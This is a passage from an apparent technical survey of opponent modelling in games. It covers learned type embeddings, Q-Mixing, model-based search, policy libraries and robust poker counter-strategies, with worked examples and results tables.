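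The alternating opponent would eventually fail this test. After an attack, the averaged prediction gives hold a probability of 0.32 and attack 0.68, so the opponent's actual choice, hold, scores 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47. After a hold, the two actions are equally likely, so either scores 1. The opponent's average is about 0.74, whereas actions drawn from the averaged prediction would average about 0.92. A rejection early in a match is harder to interpret because the averaged prediction differs from the true type until the belief has settled, so the test could reject it even when the list is complete.

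Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first ran the test on agents that had up to 20 actions to choose from and whose action probabilities changed at random from step to step. Over matches of 10,000 steps, the test was right nearly 100% of the time with most combinations of scores. It did badly when its only score compared overall action frequencies, because any two of these random agents look the same on average.

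With adaptive opponents, the test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. Some of these opponents were decision trees that responded to the agent's last few moves, and if the agent never made the moves leading to a branch, the test could not detect a wrong hypothesis about that branch. Accuracy improved considerably when the agent acted at random and so explored more of the tree. But random play worsens the agent's results in a competitive game, and the test has no way of choosing which moves would be most informative.

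### Learning the types from data

Listing types by hand is impractical for complicated games. A neural network can instead learn an embedding, a short vector that summarises how a player behaves. Players with similar behaviour get similar vectors, so the types become regions of a continuous space.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet et al., 2018) introduced ToMnet, an early and influential system of this kind that uses separate embeddings for a player's lasting character and its current mental state. A character network embeds each of the player's past episodes and sums the results. A mental state network reads the current episode so far, along with the character embedding. A third network uses both embeddings and the current situation to predict the player's next action, which object it will collect and where it will spend its time. The three networks train together on a large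 population of players, so their weights encode what is common to the population, like a prior, while the embeddings hold what ToMnet has inferred about one player, like a belief.

The comparison with Bayes' rule is close to exact in the simplest experiment. Each player had five actions and fixed action probabilities, drawn from a known distribution with a parameter α. A small α produced players that nearly always repeated one action, while a large α produced more evenly random ones. The best possible prediction after N observations, N(b) of them of action b, is

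p(b) = (N(b) + α) / (N + 5α)

This is the counting formula with α added instead of 1. After a single observation, the probability of seeing the same action again is 0.96 if α is 0.01, but only 0.25 if α is 3. ToMnet came close to the best predictions for each population without being given the formula. It did worse on players from a population unlike the one it had trained on, as an agent with the wrong prior would.

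Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained 240 neural-network players to collect objects in a small maze, and used half to train ToMnet and half to test it. Some players were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred each player's kind from its past episodes, without labels. Its embeddings were hard to interpret until the researchers limited how much information the embeddings could carry. The embeddings of players without memory then fell into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right. Learned embeddings can therefore reveal types that the author of a hand-written list might not think of.

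ToMnet observed the whole maze and one player at a time, and never had to choose an action, so these experiments do not show that its predictions would help an agent win. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet's two embeddings to teams with several kinds of agent, in a system that also chooses actions, but the setting is cooperative.

MeLIBA, the system in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (2021), connects this kind of inference to an agent's decisions. It has a similar two-level structure, in which one hidden variable, m, represents the other agent's lasting type and a second, mₜ, represents an internal state that changes during play. The model is variational, meaning its encoder outputs a probability distribution over the hidden variables instead of a single estimate. Training rewards the model for predicting the other agent's actions and penalises distributions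 that stray from a prior. As in LIAM, the reinforcement-learning loss does not update the encoder.

MeLIBA's policy receives the whole distribution, so it can respond to how uncertain the agent is. An earlier system, LIOM, gives its policy one random sample from the distribution. In the running example, an agent that considers the three types equally likely averages 0.58 by playing Counter. It would average 0.56 if it drew one type at random and played the best response to that type. The difference would grow if wrong guesses lost more reward.

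### Types from the agent's own observations

LIAM has to know what the opponent saw and did during training. Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement with a system called CLAM, which learns only from the agent's own observations. Its training relies on the fact that the opponent keeps one policy throughout an episode. The training program cuts two windows from the same episode and blanks out some of the steps in one of them. A transformer turns each window into an embedding. Training then pulls together the embeddings of two windows from the same episode and pushes apart those from different episodes. For a batch of N episodes, the loss is

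L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(c′ᵢ · c″ᵢ / δ) / Σₖ exp(c′ᵢ · c″ₖ / δ) ]

where c′ᵢ and c″ᵢ are the embeddings of the two windows from episode i, and δ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is low when each window is much more similar to its partner than to the windows from other episodes.

This is only a rough substitute for labels, because two episodes against the same opponent still count as different. With ten equally likely policies, about a tenth of the pairs that training pushes apart involve the same policy. An embedding could also lower the loss by encoding other differences between episodes, such as where the players started.

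The embeddings were still informative. Ma and colleagues tested CLAM in 50-step episodes of a predator-and-prey game like LIAM's, again with ten fixed policies for the predators. A separate network given the embeddings predicted the predators' actions with about 20% accuracy at the start, no better than chance, about 50% by step 10 and over 70% after step 30. Without the embeddings, its accuracy stayed below 50%. A classifier given the embeddings identified the correct policy 60% of the time within ten steps, compared with under 40% for embeddings trained without blanking out any steps. The embeddings for two of the policies overlapped because the predators behaved similarly under both, which matters only if the two policies call for different responses.

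CLAM also earned more reward than LIAM in all four test environments, and at least 28% more than an agent with no opponent model, averaged over five runs. It is unclear how much of its lead over LIAM came from contrastive training, because CLAM also used a transformer where LIAM used a recurrent network. The opponents came from the same ten policies throughout, so the results do not show how well CLAM would perform against a new policy.

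### Reconstructing the opponent's program

Language models can produce a much more detailed opponent model by writing a program that plays as the opponent does. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested how well language models do this in five games, including poker, a snake game and simulated tank combat. The hidden opponents were 75 programs of 29 to 443 lines of code that language models had written for earlier tournaments. In each of five rounds, the model being tested received records of 20 games between the hidden program and various rivals. It could also write up to five rivals of its own, called probes, to see how the hidden program reacted. It then submitted its reconstruction.

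Rahmani and colleagues scored each reconstruction by how far its actions were from the hidden program's in the same situations. The measure gives partial credit, so betting 90 chips instead of 100 in poker is a smaller error than folding. Across twelve models, the best reconstructions reduced this distance by 34 to 72% relative to a simple starter program, with GPT-5 achieving the largest reduction. The strongest models reproduced up to 7 of the 75 programs almost perfectly. Stronger opponents were not noticeably harder to reconstruct. However, these figures use the best of the five rounds, and the final program was worse than an earlier one for 16 to 55% of the targets, depending on the model.

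The models could make most of this progress by watching games alone. When four models were tested with and without probes, probing helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game. The average gain was substantial only for DeepSeek v4 Pro, whose mean distance fell from 0.26 to 0.20. GPT-5 gained slightly and the other two hardly at all. Better models designed probes to survive for a long time and expose the hidden program to varied situations, while weaker ones often submitted a rival that stood still. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test did not choose informative moves, and these results suggest that doing so takes considerable skill.

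Rahmani and colleagues also tried a method closer to type-based reasoning, in which the model wrote five candidate programs and a Bayesian procedure selected among them. GPT-5's mean distance was 0.23 with this method and 0.15 with repeated revision. Selection can do no better than the best of the five programs, whereas revision can correct a mistake they all share. The comparison is somewhat unfair to selection, because that method saw only one round of games.

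To test whether a reconstruction helps an agent win, Rahmani and colleagues had five language models write programs to beat 20 of the hidden opponents in four of the games. Each language model did this under three conditions: with only the rules of the game, with the reconstructed code, and with the opponent's true code. For all five, the average win rate was higher with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and highest with the true code.

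Challengers that did badly with only the rules gained the most from seeing code. Stronger ones often found a good counter-strategy by themselves in the later rounds, so seeing code helped them less. Part of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact. The gain is the win rate with code minus the win rate without it, so a challenger that was merely unlucky without code will seem to have gained more. The hidden programs never adapted to a challenger or concealed how they played, as a real rival might.

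## Changing the agent's policy to fit the model

In the running example, an agent that knows its opponent's type can look up the best response in a table. Most games have too many situations for such a table, and the agent usually has only a belief about its opponent. Researchers have used predictions about the opponent to choose actions in four main ways. An agent can take the prediction as an extra input to its network, use it to average action-values learned against known opponents, plan ahead against the predicted opponent, or use the prediction to choose from a library of trained policies. In the most direct recent comparison, the agent that earned the most had not learned to identify its opponent.

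### Giving the prediction to the network

The simplest change is to add the opponent model's output, z, to the network's input. The agent then learns Q(s, a, z) instead of Q(s, a), and training determines how the value of each action depends on z. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues describe this as a popular approach when z is a learned summary of the opponent's policy. LIAM and MeLIBA both work this way. The agent has to face varied opponents in training, because using z doesn't improve its value estimates if it only ever faces one.

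He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early version called the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON). One network reads the state, and another reads features of the opponent's past behaviour, such as how often it has made each kind of move. The concatenated version of DRON joins the two networks' hidden layers end to end and computes action-values from the result. The mixture-of-experts version has several separate sets of action-values, called experts, and uses the opponent network to weight them:

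Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The weights wᵢ sum to one. The formula resembles an average over the opponent's possible actions, Σ_b μ(b | s) Q(s, a, b), but no expert is assigned to a particular action or type. In the basic design, both networks learn only from errors in the action-values, so the opponent model is implicit. He and colleagues also trained explicit versions, in which the opponent network was also trained to predict the opponent's action or type.

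Their first test was a soccer game on a 6-by-9 grid, against a scripted opponent that chose at random, before each game, whether to attack or defend. Once training had settled, the concatenated version averaged a reward of 0.660 and the mixture of experts 0.675, compared with 0.616 for an ordinary network that treated the opponent as part of the environment. He and colleagues also tested each agent against the two modes separately, along with two specialists that had trained against only one mode. The last column averages the two results:

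| Agent | Against attacker | Against defender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist trained on the attacker | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.69 |
| Specialist trained on the defender | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary network | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.65 |
| DRON, concatenated | 0.875 | 0.493 | 0.68 |
| DRON, mixture of experts | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.68 |

He and colleagues point out that DRON comes close to the better specialist against both modes, while the ordinary network falls short against the attacker. But the specialist trained on the attacker does as well as DRON overall, using the same policy against both modes. Even an agent that always knew the mode and used the right specialist would average only 0.70, so an agent gains little in this game by identifying its opponent. Most of DRON's lead over the ordinary network probably came from learning better when the training opponents were mixed.

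Adapting to the opponent matters more in the second test, a quiz game. The players see a question one word at a time and can interrupt to answer, earning 10 points for a correct answer and losing 5 for a wrong one. Waiting reveals more clues but gives the opponent a chance to answer first. The opponents were recordings of human players, and DRON received each player's average answering position and error rate. The ordinary network averaged 0.95 points per question, the concatenated version 1.04 and the mixture of experts 1.29. The difference was largest against cautious players, who usually answered in the last quarter of the question. The ordinary network averaged −1.01 against them because it often interrupted too early and answered wrongly, while the two versions of DRON averaged 0.81 and 0.56. Identifying the opponent was easy here, because DRON's features summarised each player's past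 record and the recordings could not react to DRON's play.

Training the opponent network to make explicit predictions helped only the concatenated version. In the quiz game, predicting when the opponent would answer raised that version's average from 1.04 to 1.34 but lowered the mixture of experts' average from 1.29 to 1.00. He et al. suggest that the experts had already divided up the opponents in a way that suited the action-values, and that the extra labels did not match this division.

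A network can also fail to use the prediction. Petran and Edelkamp argue that a short summary of the opponent's intentions would have little influence next to the much larger encoding of the map, so they supply their heatmap as an extra layer of the map.

A language model can add its own prediction about the opponent to its input. Xie and colleagues asked models playing hide-and-seek to state the opponent's strategy, its next action and the best reply before choosing a move. Against an opponent that reasons about how its rival learns, this format raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points per 50-round match. Its gain of 1.7 points as seeker was too small to distinguish from chance. Against a much simpler opponent, which repeats actions that win and changes those that lose, the same format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. Telling a model to predict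 first does not ensure that the prediction is good or that the move follows from it.

### Averaging action-values over known opponents

When the prediction is a belief over a list of types, the agent can combine what it has learned against each type separately. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, call this Q-Mixing. They train one action-value function Qₖ against each type k, and the agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

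Q(s, a) = Σₖ β(k | s) Qₖ(s, a)

where β(k | s) is the agent's belief that it faces type k. If the mix of opponents changes, the agent changes the weights and needs no further training. DRON's mixture of experts has a similar formula, but it trains all its experts together and leaves their meaning open.

Smith and colleagues prove that the formula is exact when the agent makes a single decision. In the running example, after one attack the agent assigns probability 0.8 to an Aggressor and 0.2 to a Turtle. Counter is then worth 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.604, Press 0.496 and Guard 0.468.

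In longer games the formula is an approximation, because the agent will learn more about its opponent as it plays. Smith and colleagues describe the error as using the current belief in place of later ones. Each Qₖ is the return from taking an action and then playing the best response to type k. Averaging these returns amounts to assuming that the agent will know the type from the next step onwards, so an action gets no extra value for helping to reveal it.

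Suppose the running example lasts two rounds, the three types are equally likely, and the agent can learn about its opponent only by scouting. Scouting reveals the opponent's type and has a 0.50 probability of winning the round. An agent that scouts first can expect 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19 wins, and one that plays Counter twice can expect 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.16. But Q-Mixing values Counter in the first round at 0.58 + 0.69 = 1.27, so an agent using it does not scout.

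Smith and colleagues also give a version that corrects the error by computing how the belief will change after each possible observation. It found an optimal policy in a small soccer game after 14 passes over the game's situations. However, it needs a full model of the game and of what the agent would observe against every opponent, and such a model is rarely available.

The belief comes from a classifier trained to identify the opponent from the agent's current observation. Its training data are the stored games from which the agent learned each Qₖ, so it needs no new games. The classifier also limits the effect of unreliable values. If a situation arises only against type 2, Q₁ will be poorly trained there, but the situation is evidence for type 2, so Q₁ gets little weight.

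In the soccer game, Smith and colleagues compared Q-Mixing with a single network trained against an even mixture of five opponents, using the same total experience. Q-Mixing did slightly better across 860 different mixtures. They also tested it in Gathering, where two players harvest apples that grow back more slowly as the orchard empties. Even with fixed weights, Q-Mixing earned more there than a network trained on the mixture. The published version, *Learning to play against any mixture of opponents* (2023), explains that splitting the problem helps because a network that trains against one opponent at a time cannot attribute one opponent's behaviour to another. The specialist for one opponent averaged a return of 228 against it, compared with 208 for the network trained on the mixture, although the confidence intervals overlap.

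Adding the classifier raised returns across the mixtures in Gathering, but also made them much more variable. When the classifier misidentified the opponent, the agent could play badly for the whole episode. Q-Mixing also has to evaluate one network per opponent at every step, but Smith and colleagues showed that a single network of ordinary size could learn to imitate the fixed-weight version with little loss.

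### Planning against the predicted opponent

An agent that can simulate the game can use a predicted opponent to work out the consequences of its actions before it moves. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, used simulation to anticipate opponents that are themselves learning or reasoning about the agent. Their system, MBOM, begins with a network that predicts the opponent's next action and a learned model of the game, which predicts the next state and rewards from both players' actions. During play, it repeats four steps:

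1. It adjusts the action predictor to fit the opponent's real moves. This is the level-0 model.
2. In simulation, the agent plays as it would against the level-0 model. MBOM tries random sequences of opponent actions a few steps ahead and keeps the ones that work best for the opponent.
3. It trains a copy of the predictor on those actions. The copy is the level-1 model, an opponent that has anticipated the agent's reply to level 0. MBOM can repeat the process for higher levels.
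4. It weights the levels by how well each explains the opponent's last ten actions, using Bayes' rule, and averages their predictions.

In MBOM, the agent's policy then takes the averaged prediction as an input, much as in DRON. The search finds good moves for the opponent, but the agent still chooses its own move with a policy it learned in advance.

Yu and colleagues tested MBOM as a goalkeeper in a simulated football duel. It won 59.5% of games against shooters with fixed policies, 51.3% against shooters that kept learning, and 64.2% against shooters that also modelled the goalkeeper. A standard policy-gradient agent with no opponent model won 40.6%, 21.5% and 25.8% against the same three groups. Without its higher levels of simulated reasoning, MBOM did about as well against fixed opponents but worse against the others, so those levels help mainly when the opponent adapts.

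MBOM often played well even when its weights did not favour the right level. Level 0 should receive most of the weight against a fixed opponent, and level 1 against one that models the agent. Yu and colleagues explain that a few real moves may not be enough to correct an inaccurate level-0 model, whose errors carry over to every higher level. They suggest that the weighted average can still resemble the opponent when no single level does. The simulation also takes a lot of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

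*Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OMIS, a system that searches over the agent's own actions. OMIS is a transformer with three outputs: an actor that proposes the agent's action, an imitator that predicts the opponent's action, and a critic that estimates the agent's return. Jing and colleagues first trained a best response to each of ten opponent policies, then trained the transformer on games between these policies and their best responses. The transformer's input includes a record of the opponent's recent play, so all three outputs can adapt to a new opponent without changing the network's weights.

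On each turn, OMIS runs M simulations of every legal action. The imitator supplies the opponent's moves, the actor supplies the agent's later moves, and the rules of the game determine what happens. After L further steps, the critic estimates the rest of the return. The score of action a is the average over the simulations:

Q̂(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴸr_L + γᴸ⁺¹V(s_L₊₁) ]

OMIS takes the action with the highest score if the size of that score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the actor's proposal. The threshold protects only crudely against a wrong model, since a large predicted return may be unreliable. Still, removing the threshold clearly reduced returns in two of the three test games.

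Those games were a predator-and-prey game, a foraging game and a cooperative cooking game, with opponents that changed policy between episodes. OMIS earned higher average returns than DRON, LIAM, MeLIBA and MBOM, and it did considerably better with search than with the actor alone. The search did not need very accurate forecasts. When all the opponents were new to it, the imitator predicted 46% of their actions correctly in the predator-and-prey game, 56% in foraging and 64% in cooking.

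A different search method that used a fixed, scripted opponent model sometimes did worse than the actor with no search. The fixed model may not be the only cause, because the search algorithms in this comparison also differed. Goodman and Lucas had found that fixed models did similar harm in their evolutionary planner.

Jing and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that the search cannot lower the agent's expected return against the opponent that OMIS identifies. The guarantee does not cover the real opponent if OMIS has misidentified it. They also show that OMIS treats an unfamiliar opponent as the training opponent with the most similar action probabilities. This may lead the agent to choose the wrong policy, since even a close forecast of an opponent's actions can do so.

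In the main experiments, OMIS had the true rules of the game. With a learned model of the rules, it lost some of its advantage but still did better than the actor alone. Jing and colleagues tested OMIS only in games with perfect information. They expect it to have more trouble with opponents that keep learning.

### Choosing from a library of responses

An agent can save time during play by choosing among several complete policies trained in advance, instead of simulating every legal action. The obvious rule is to estimate the opponent's type and follow the policy trained against that type. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with a selector that does not need to identify the opponent's type.

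Kalanther and colleagues take their opponent types from level-k reasoning, a theory of how people think about one another's choices in games. A level-0 player follows a simple baseline policy, a level-1 player plays a best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In a pursuit game, they trained evaders up to level 8 and a separate pursuer policy for each evader level from 0 to 8.

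The game takes place on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, where an evader has up to 100 steps to reach its destination. The agent controls two pursuers. One flies above the buildings and sees a wide area. The other moves at ground level and sees less, but it can look into places hidden from above, and only it can capture the evader. The agent earns a reward only for a capture, and discounting makes early captures worth more. The evader keeps the same level throughout an episode, while the agent can switch policies at every step.

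Kalanther and colleagues trained three selectors. The offline classifier learned to name the evader's level from games in which the pursuers followed one policy throughout. The on-policy classifier chose policies according to its own estimates and learned from the games that resulted, with the evader's true level as the label. Both classifiers then followed the policy paired with the level they considered most likely. The return-trained selector used reinforcement learning, with the nine policies as its possible actions and captures as its reward. The table sets its return at 100:

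| Selector | Return | Accuracy in naming the evader's level |
|---|---|---|
| Offline classifier | 83 | Starts to fall after about five steps |
| On-policy classifier | 90 | Higher throughout, and generally rises |
| Return-trained selector | 100 | Does not name a level |

The return-trained selector, which learned directly from reward, earned 11.2% more than the on-policy classifier and 19.8% more than the offline one. The on-policy classifier was more accurate than the offline classifier and earned about 8% more, so better identification helped, but not enough to match the selector.

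The nine policies differed in both performance and behaviour, so the gap cannot be explained by their being interchangeable. From the start of an episode, the policy paired with an evader had a win rate 32% higher, on average, than the alternatives. In the same situations, the mean total variation distance between the policies' action probabilities was 0.55, where 0 means the policies are identical and 1 means they never choose the same action.

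Restricting the agent to a library seems to have barely lowered its return in this game. Kalanther and colleagues also trained a policy that controlled the pursuers directly, and the return-trained selector reached a similar return with 60% fewer training steps. The 60% excludes the 17 training stages, of 20 million steps each, that produced the evaders and the pursuer library. Kalanther and colleagues treat these stages as common to both methods, because the direct policy trained against the same evaders, and producing those evaders already requires most of the pursuer policies. A designer who started with a ready-made set of opponents would need additional training to build the library.

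### Why the likeliest type can be the wrong guide

Kalanther and colleagues offer two explanations for the classifiers' lower returns. One is that the best response to the likeliest type need not have the highest expected return. In the running example, suppose that 40% of opponents are Turtles, 30% are Aggressors and 30% are Raiders, and the agent has to choose a policy for the first round:

| Agent's policy | Aggressor (0.3) | Turtle (0.4) | Raider (0.3) | Expected win rate |
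|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Press | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.544 |
| Guard | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.552 |

The most likely type is the Turtle, and the best response to it is Press, which has the lowest expected win rate of the three. The agent's belief is exactly right, so the loss comes entirely from acting as if the opponent were certain to be a Turtle.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of a classifier's usefulness because it counts every mistake equally. An agent that mistakes a Raider for an Aggressor plays Counter and wins 16 percentage points less often than it would with Guard. If it mistakes the Raider for a Turtle, it plays Press and wins 30 points less often. Before the first round, a classifier that always answers "Turtle" is right 40% of the time and one that always answers "Aggressor" 30%, but the agent wins more often with the second because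 it then plays Counter.

This problem disappears once the agent is sure of the opponent's type. In the running example, that usually takes only a few rounds. It could take much longer in the pursuit game, where the evader is often out of sight.

An agent can use a classifier and still avoid the problem if it weights each policy's expected return by its belief about the opponent, as Q-Mixing does. Kalanther and colleagues did not test such a selector, so it is unclear how much of the 11.2% gap comes from following only the most likely level. Differences between the networks may also have contributed, since the return-trained selector had a recurrent memory and the paper mentions only ordinary layers for the classifiers.

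### Using a response changes the situation

The other explanation is that switching policies leads to situations the policies were not trained on. A best response maximises the expected return from the start of the game. Its actions in situations that never arise in its own games don't affect that return, so even an exact best response can play badly there. A learned policy has also had little or no practice in those situations.

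Suppose the pursuers spend 20 steps following a policy trained against evaders that head straight for their destination, and the agent then correctly concludes that this evader takes detours. In training, the policy for that evader would have had its pursuers somewhere else by now, so it may not be able to recover from their current positions. The offline classifier has a similar problem because it learned from games without switching, which could explain why its accuracy starts to fall after about five steps.

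Q-Mixing's protection against unreliable values only partly solves this problem. It works when an unfamiliar situation is evidence against an opponent type. But if the agent's own earlier choices led to the situation, the correct type can keep a high weight even though its action-values are unreliable.

Kalanther and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first counted how often the return-trained selector chose the policy paired with the evader's true level. It did so only intermittently, and late in an episode its rate was about the same as random choice, or lower. This shows that high returns did not require matching the policy to the opponent. But the selector was not given the true level, so some of its choices may have hedged between several possible evaders. The late-episode results also come only from longer chases, since a capture ends the episode.

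They also built a delayed oracle, which follows a classifier's choices for a set number of steps, then is given the evader's true level and uses the paired policy from then on. Its return fell rapidly as the delay grew, eventually dropping below that of the return-trained selector. The rapid fall suggests that early choices are hard to undo. The comparison with the selector is weaker evidence, because an oracle with a very long delay is almost the same as the classifier it follows, and both classifiers already had lower returns than the selector. A more direct test would be to give a return-trained selector the evader's true level and check whether it still chose policies other than the paired one.

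A response can also change the opponent. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent opens by removing two, and the player can then remove one or two. A perfect opponent can win against either move, so each works only if the opponent makes a mistake. Every use gives the opponent another chance to learn the right reply, so a move's past wins can overstate its chance of winning again.

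Some strong programs learn from their opponents during a match. Between sessions of a 120,000-hand poker match, Libratus computed new responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. The evaders in the pursuit game never learned from the pursuers, so Kalanther and colleagues' results do not show how well a return-trained selector would do against an opponent that learns.

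## Opponents seen only a few times

Libratus played 120,000 hands against its opponents, but a person playing a poker program may leave after two or three hundred. In *Bayes' Bluff* (2012, first presented in 2005), Southey, Bowling and colleagues tried to exploit opponents within 200 hands. Their main game, two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, has about 10¹⁸ states, so a program will almost never meet the same situation twice in so short a match. Even Leduc hold'em, a research game they designed with six cards and two rounds of betting, has 936 distinguishable situations. If the opponent makes two or three decisions a hand, 200 hands give 400 to 600 observations, most from a few common situations. Many are also incomplete, because the opponent's cards stay hidden when a hand ends in a fold.

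Luck also makes it hard to tell whether a model is helping. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) puts the standard deviation of a single poker hand at about 6,000 millibets, where a millibet is a thousandth of a bet. After 200 hands, the agent's average result therefore has a standard error of about 420 millibets per hand, while a strong player hopes to win about 50. Ganzfried (2025) judged that opponent modelling had achieved quite limited success so far in games with hidden information.

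### Starting from a prior

A prior lets the agent make sensible predictions in situations it has hardly seen. For Leduc hold'em, Southey and colleagues used a separate Dirichlet prior for each situation, which amounts to giving fold, call and raise a starting count of 2 each. If the agent then sees the opponent raise once in some situation, its predicted probability of another raise there increases only from 1/3 to 3/7. But because the priors are separate, that observation doesn't change the agent's predictions for any other situation.

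Texas hold'em needs a prior that links situations. A poker expert supplied one that describes a whole policy with ten numbers. Five cover the opponent's own habits: how strong a hand it needs to open the betting and to raise, how often it bluffs and folds relative to equilibrium play, and how often it plays a strong hand slowly as a trap. The other five describe how the opponent thinks the agent plays. With this prior, seeing a single bluff raises the predicted rate of bluffing throughout the game. However, the prior cannot represent an opponent whose habits don't fit the ten numbers, just as a list of types can omit the true one.

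The agent updates either prior with Bayes' rule. Write μ(b | x, D) for the probability that the opponent plays b when the public situation is x and its private cards are D. If the players reveal their cards, the probability of the opponent's decisions is proportional to

Πᵢ μ(bᵢ | xᵢ, D)

If someone folds, the agent has to add up this product over every set of cards the opponent might have held:

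Σ_D Πᵢ μ(bᵢ | xᵢ, D)

The agent learns less about the opponent's type when it folds, because it doesn't see the opponent's hand. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally likely, and the opponent raises with every strong hand. An honest opponent also raises with 10% of its weak hands, and a bluffer with 60%. If the agent calls a raise and sees a weak hand, the odds that it faces a bluffer go up sixfold. If it folds to the raise, it has only the overall raising rates to compare, 80% for the bluffer and 55% for the honest player, so the odds go up by a factor of 1.45. About five folded hands provide as much evidence as one revealed bluff.

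A program without a prior can get stuck with a wrong model of its opponent. Southey and colleagues compared their method with Vexbot, a leading poker program of the time that relied on observed frequencies. After some bad luck, Vexbot could estimate that its opponent always had the winning hand in a certain situation. It would then fold there, and so never observe the cards that would have corrected the estimate.

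Exact calculation was too slow, so Southey and colleagues drew 1,000 complete policies from the prior and weighted each by how well it explained the hands so far. They tried three responses. The first, the Bayesian best response, maximises expected winnings over all 1,000 policies. The second is a best response to the most probable policy. The third, Thompson sampling, picks one policy at random according to the weights and plays a best response to it.

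Southey and colleagues ran 1,000 matches of 200 hands in Leduc hold'em against opponents drawn from the same prior. All three responses won clearly more than Vexbot, and their total winnings were similar. The Bayesian best response was more erratic than the other two and took longer to reach a steady rate of winning, which they reached within ten hands. In Texas hold'em, they tested only Thompson sampling, which did about as well as Vexbot over 280 matches, with a small lead towards the end. They suggest that 200 hands may not be enough to find a good model in such a large game.

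These opponents were new to the agent, but they came from the distribution it had assumed. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that this is the best case for a Bayesian method. They also tested the Leduc agents against an equilibrium player, which fits the prior poorly. In fewer than 20 hands, one of the 1,000 sampled policies had nearly all the weight, though it was almost certainly wrong.

### What a best response does against the wrong opponent

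Even a model based on plenty of data can be dangerous if the agent then faces a different opponent. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, modelled seven Texas hold'em programs, typically from five million recorded hands each. To make the calculations feasible, they used a simplified game that treats similar cards as identical. They computed a best response to each model, then played it in the full game against all seven programs and an eighth that was close to equilibrium.

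The best response to A60, a badly flawed program, won 2,170 millibets per hand from it. Against the other seven programs it lost between 305 and 701 per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750. All the other best responses lost to A60, although the near-equilibrium program beat it by 93. Even a small difference between opponents reduced winnings. S1239 and S1399 differed only in how long the same equilibrium-finding algorithm had run, but S1239 lost 106 to its own best response and only 75 to the best response to S1399.

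### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' remedy was to compute a response on the assumption that the model is right only part of the time. Before each hand, a hidden coin toss decides whether the opponent has to follow the model. With probability p it does, and otherwise it can play in whatever way hurts the agent most. The agent's equilibrium policy in this altered game is the restricted Nash response. If μ̂ is the model, this policy maximises

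p U(π, μ̂) + (1 − p) min_μ U(π, μ)

The second term contains the agent's return against the worst possible opponent. Setting p to 0 gives equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model. For any p above 0, a policy can earn more against the model than the restricted Nash response only by being more exploitable. Otherwise it would score higher on the formula, which the restricted Nash response maximizes.

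If the model in the running example is the Aggressor, the restricted Nash response is the coin toss between Counter and Press when p is below 0.625, and Counter when p is above it. Poker allows many compromises between these extremes, because the agent can depart from equilibrium mainly where that gains a lot and risks little. Johanson and colleagues found that an agent could become much less exploitable by giving up a small part of its winnings against the model.

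They set p separately for each of the seven programs so that the response's exploitability was about 100 millibets per hand. The table gives winnings in millibets per hand, both against the program that each response targets and averaged over all eight programs:

| Target | Best response, against target | Best response, average | Restricted Nash, against target | Restricted Nash, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
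| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

The restricted responses kept most of the winnings against the stronger programs, though much less against A60 and A80, and none had a negative average. But the mean of the seven restricted responses was 56, the same as the near-equilibrium program's average. An agent that chose one of the seven at random would therefore gain nothing over equilibrium play, so it has to choose one that suits its opponent.

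Johanson and colleagues tested this with an agent that had four responses and chose among them based on its winnings in matches of 1,000 hands. The opponents included two competition programs, Bluffbot and Monash, which other developers had built independently, so they are among the most convincingly new opponents in this literature. The agent won more from these two than the near-equilibrium program did when its four responses were restricted Nash responses, but it did poorly when they were best responses.

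The agent that chose among best responses won more on average against the four programs those responses targeted than the near-equilibrium program did, but only because it won a huge amount from one of them. Part of the reason it didn't do better may be that 1,000 hands are too few to choose a response well. The standard error of an average over 1,000 hands is about 190 millibets, which is larger than most of the differences between the responses.

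### Setting trust by the amount of data

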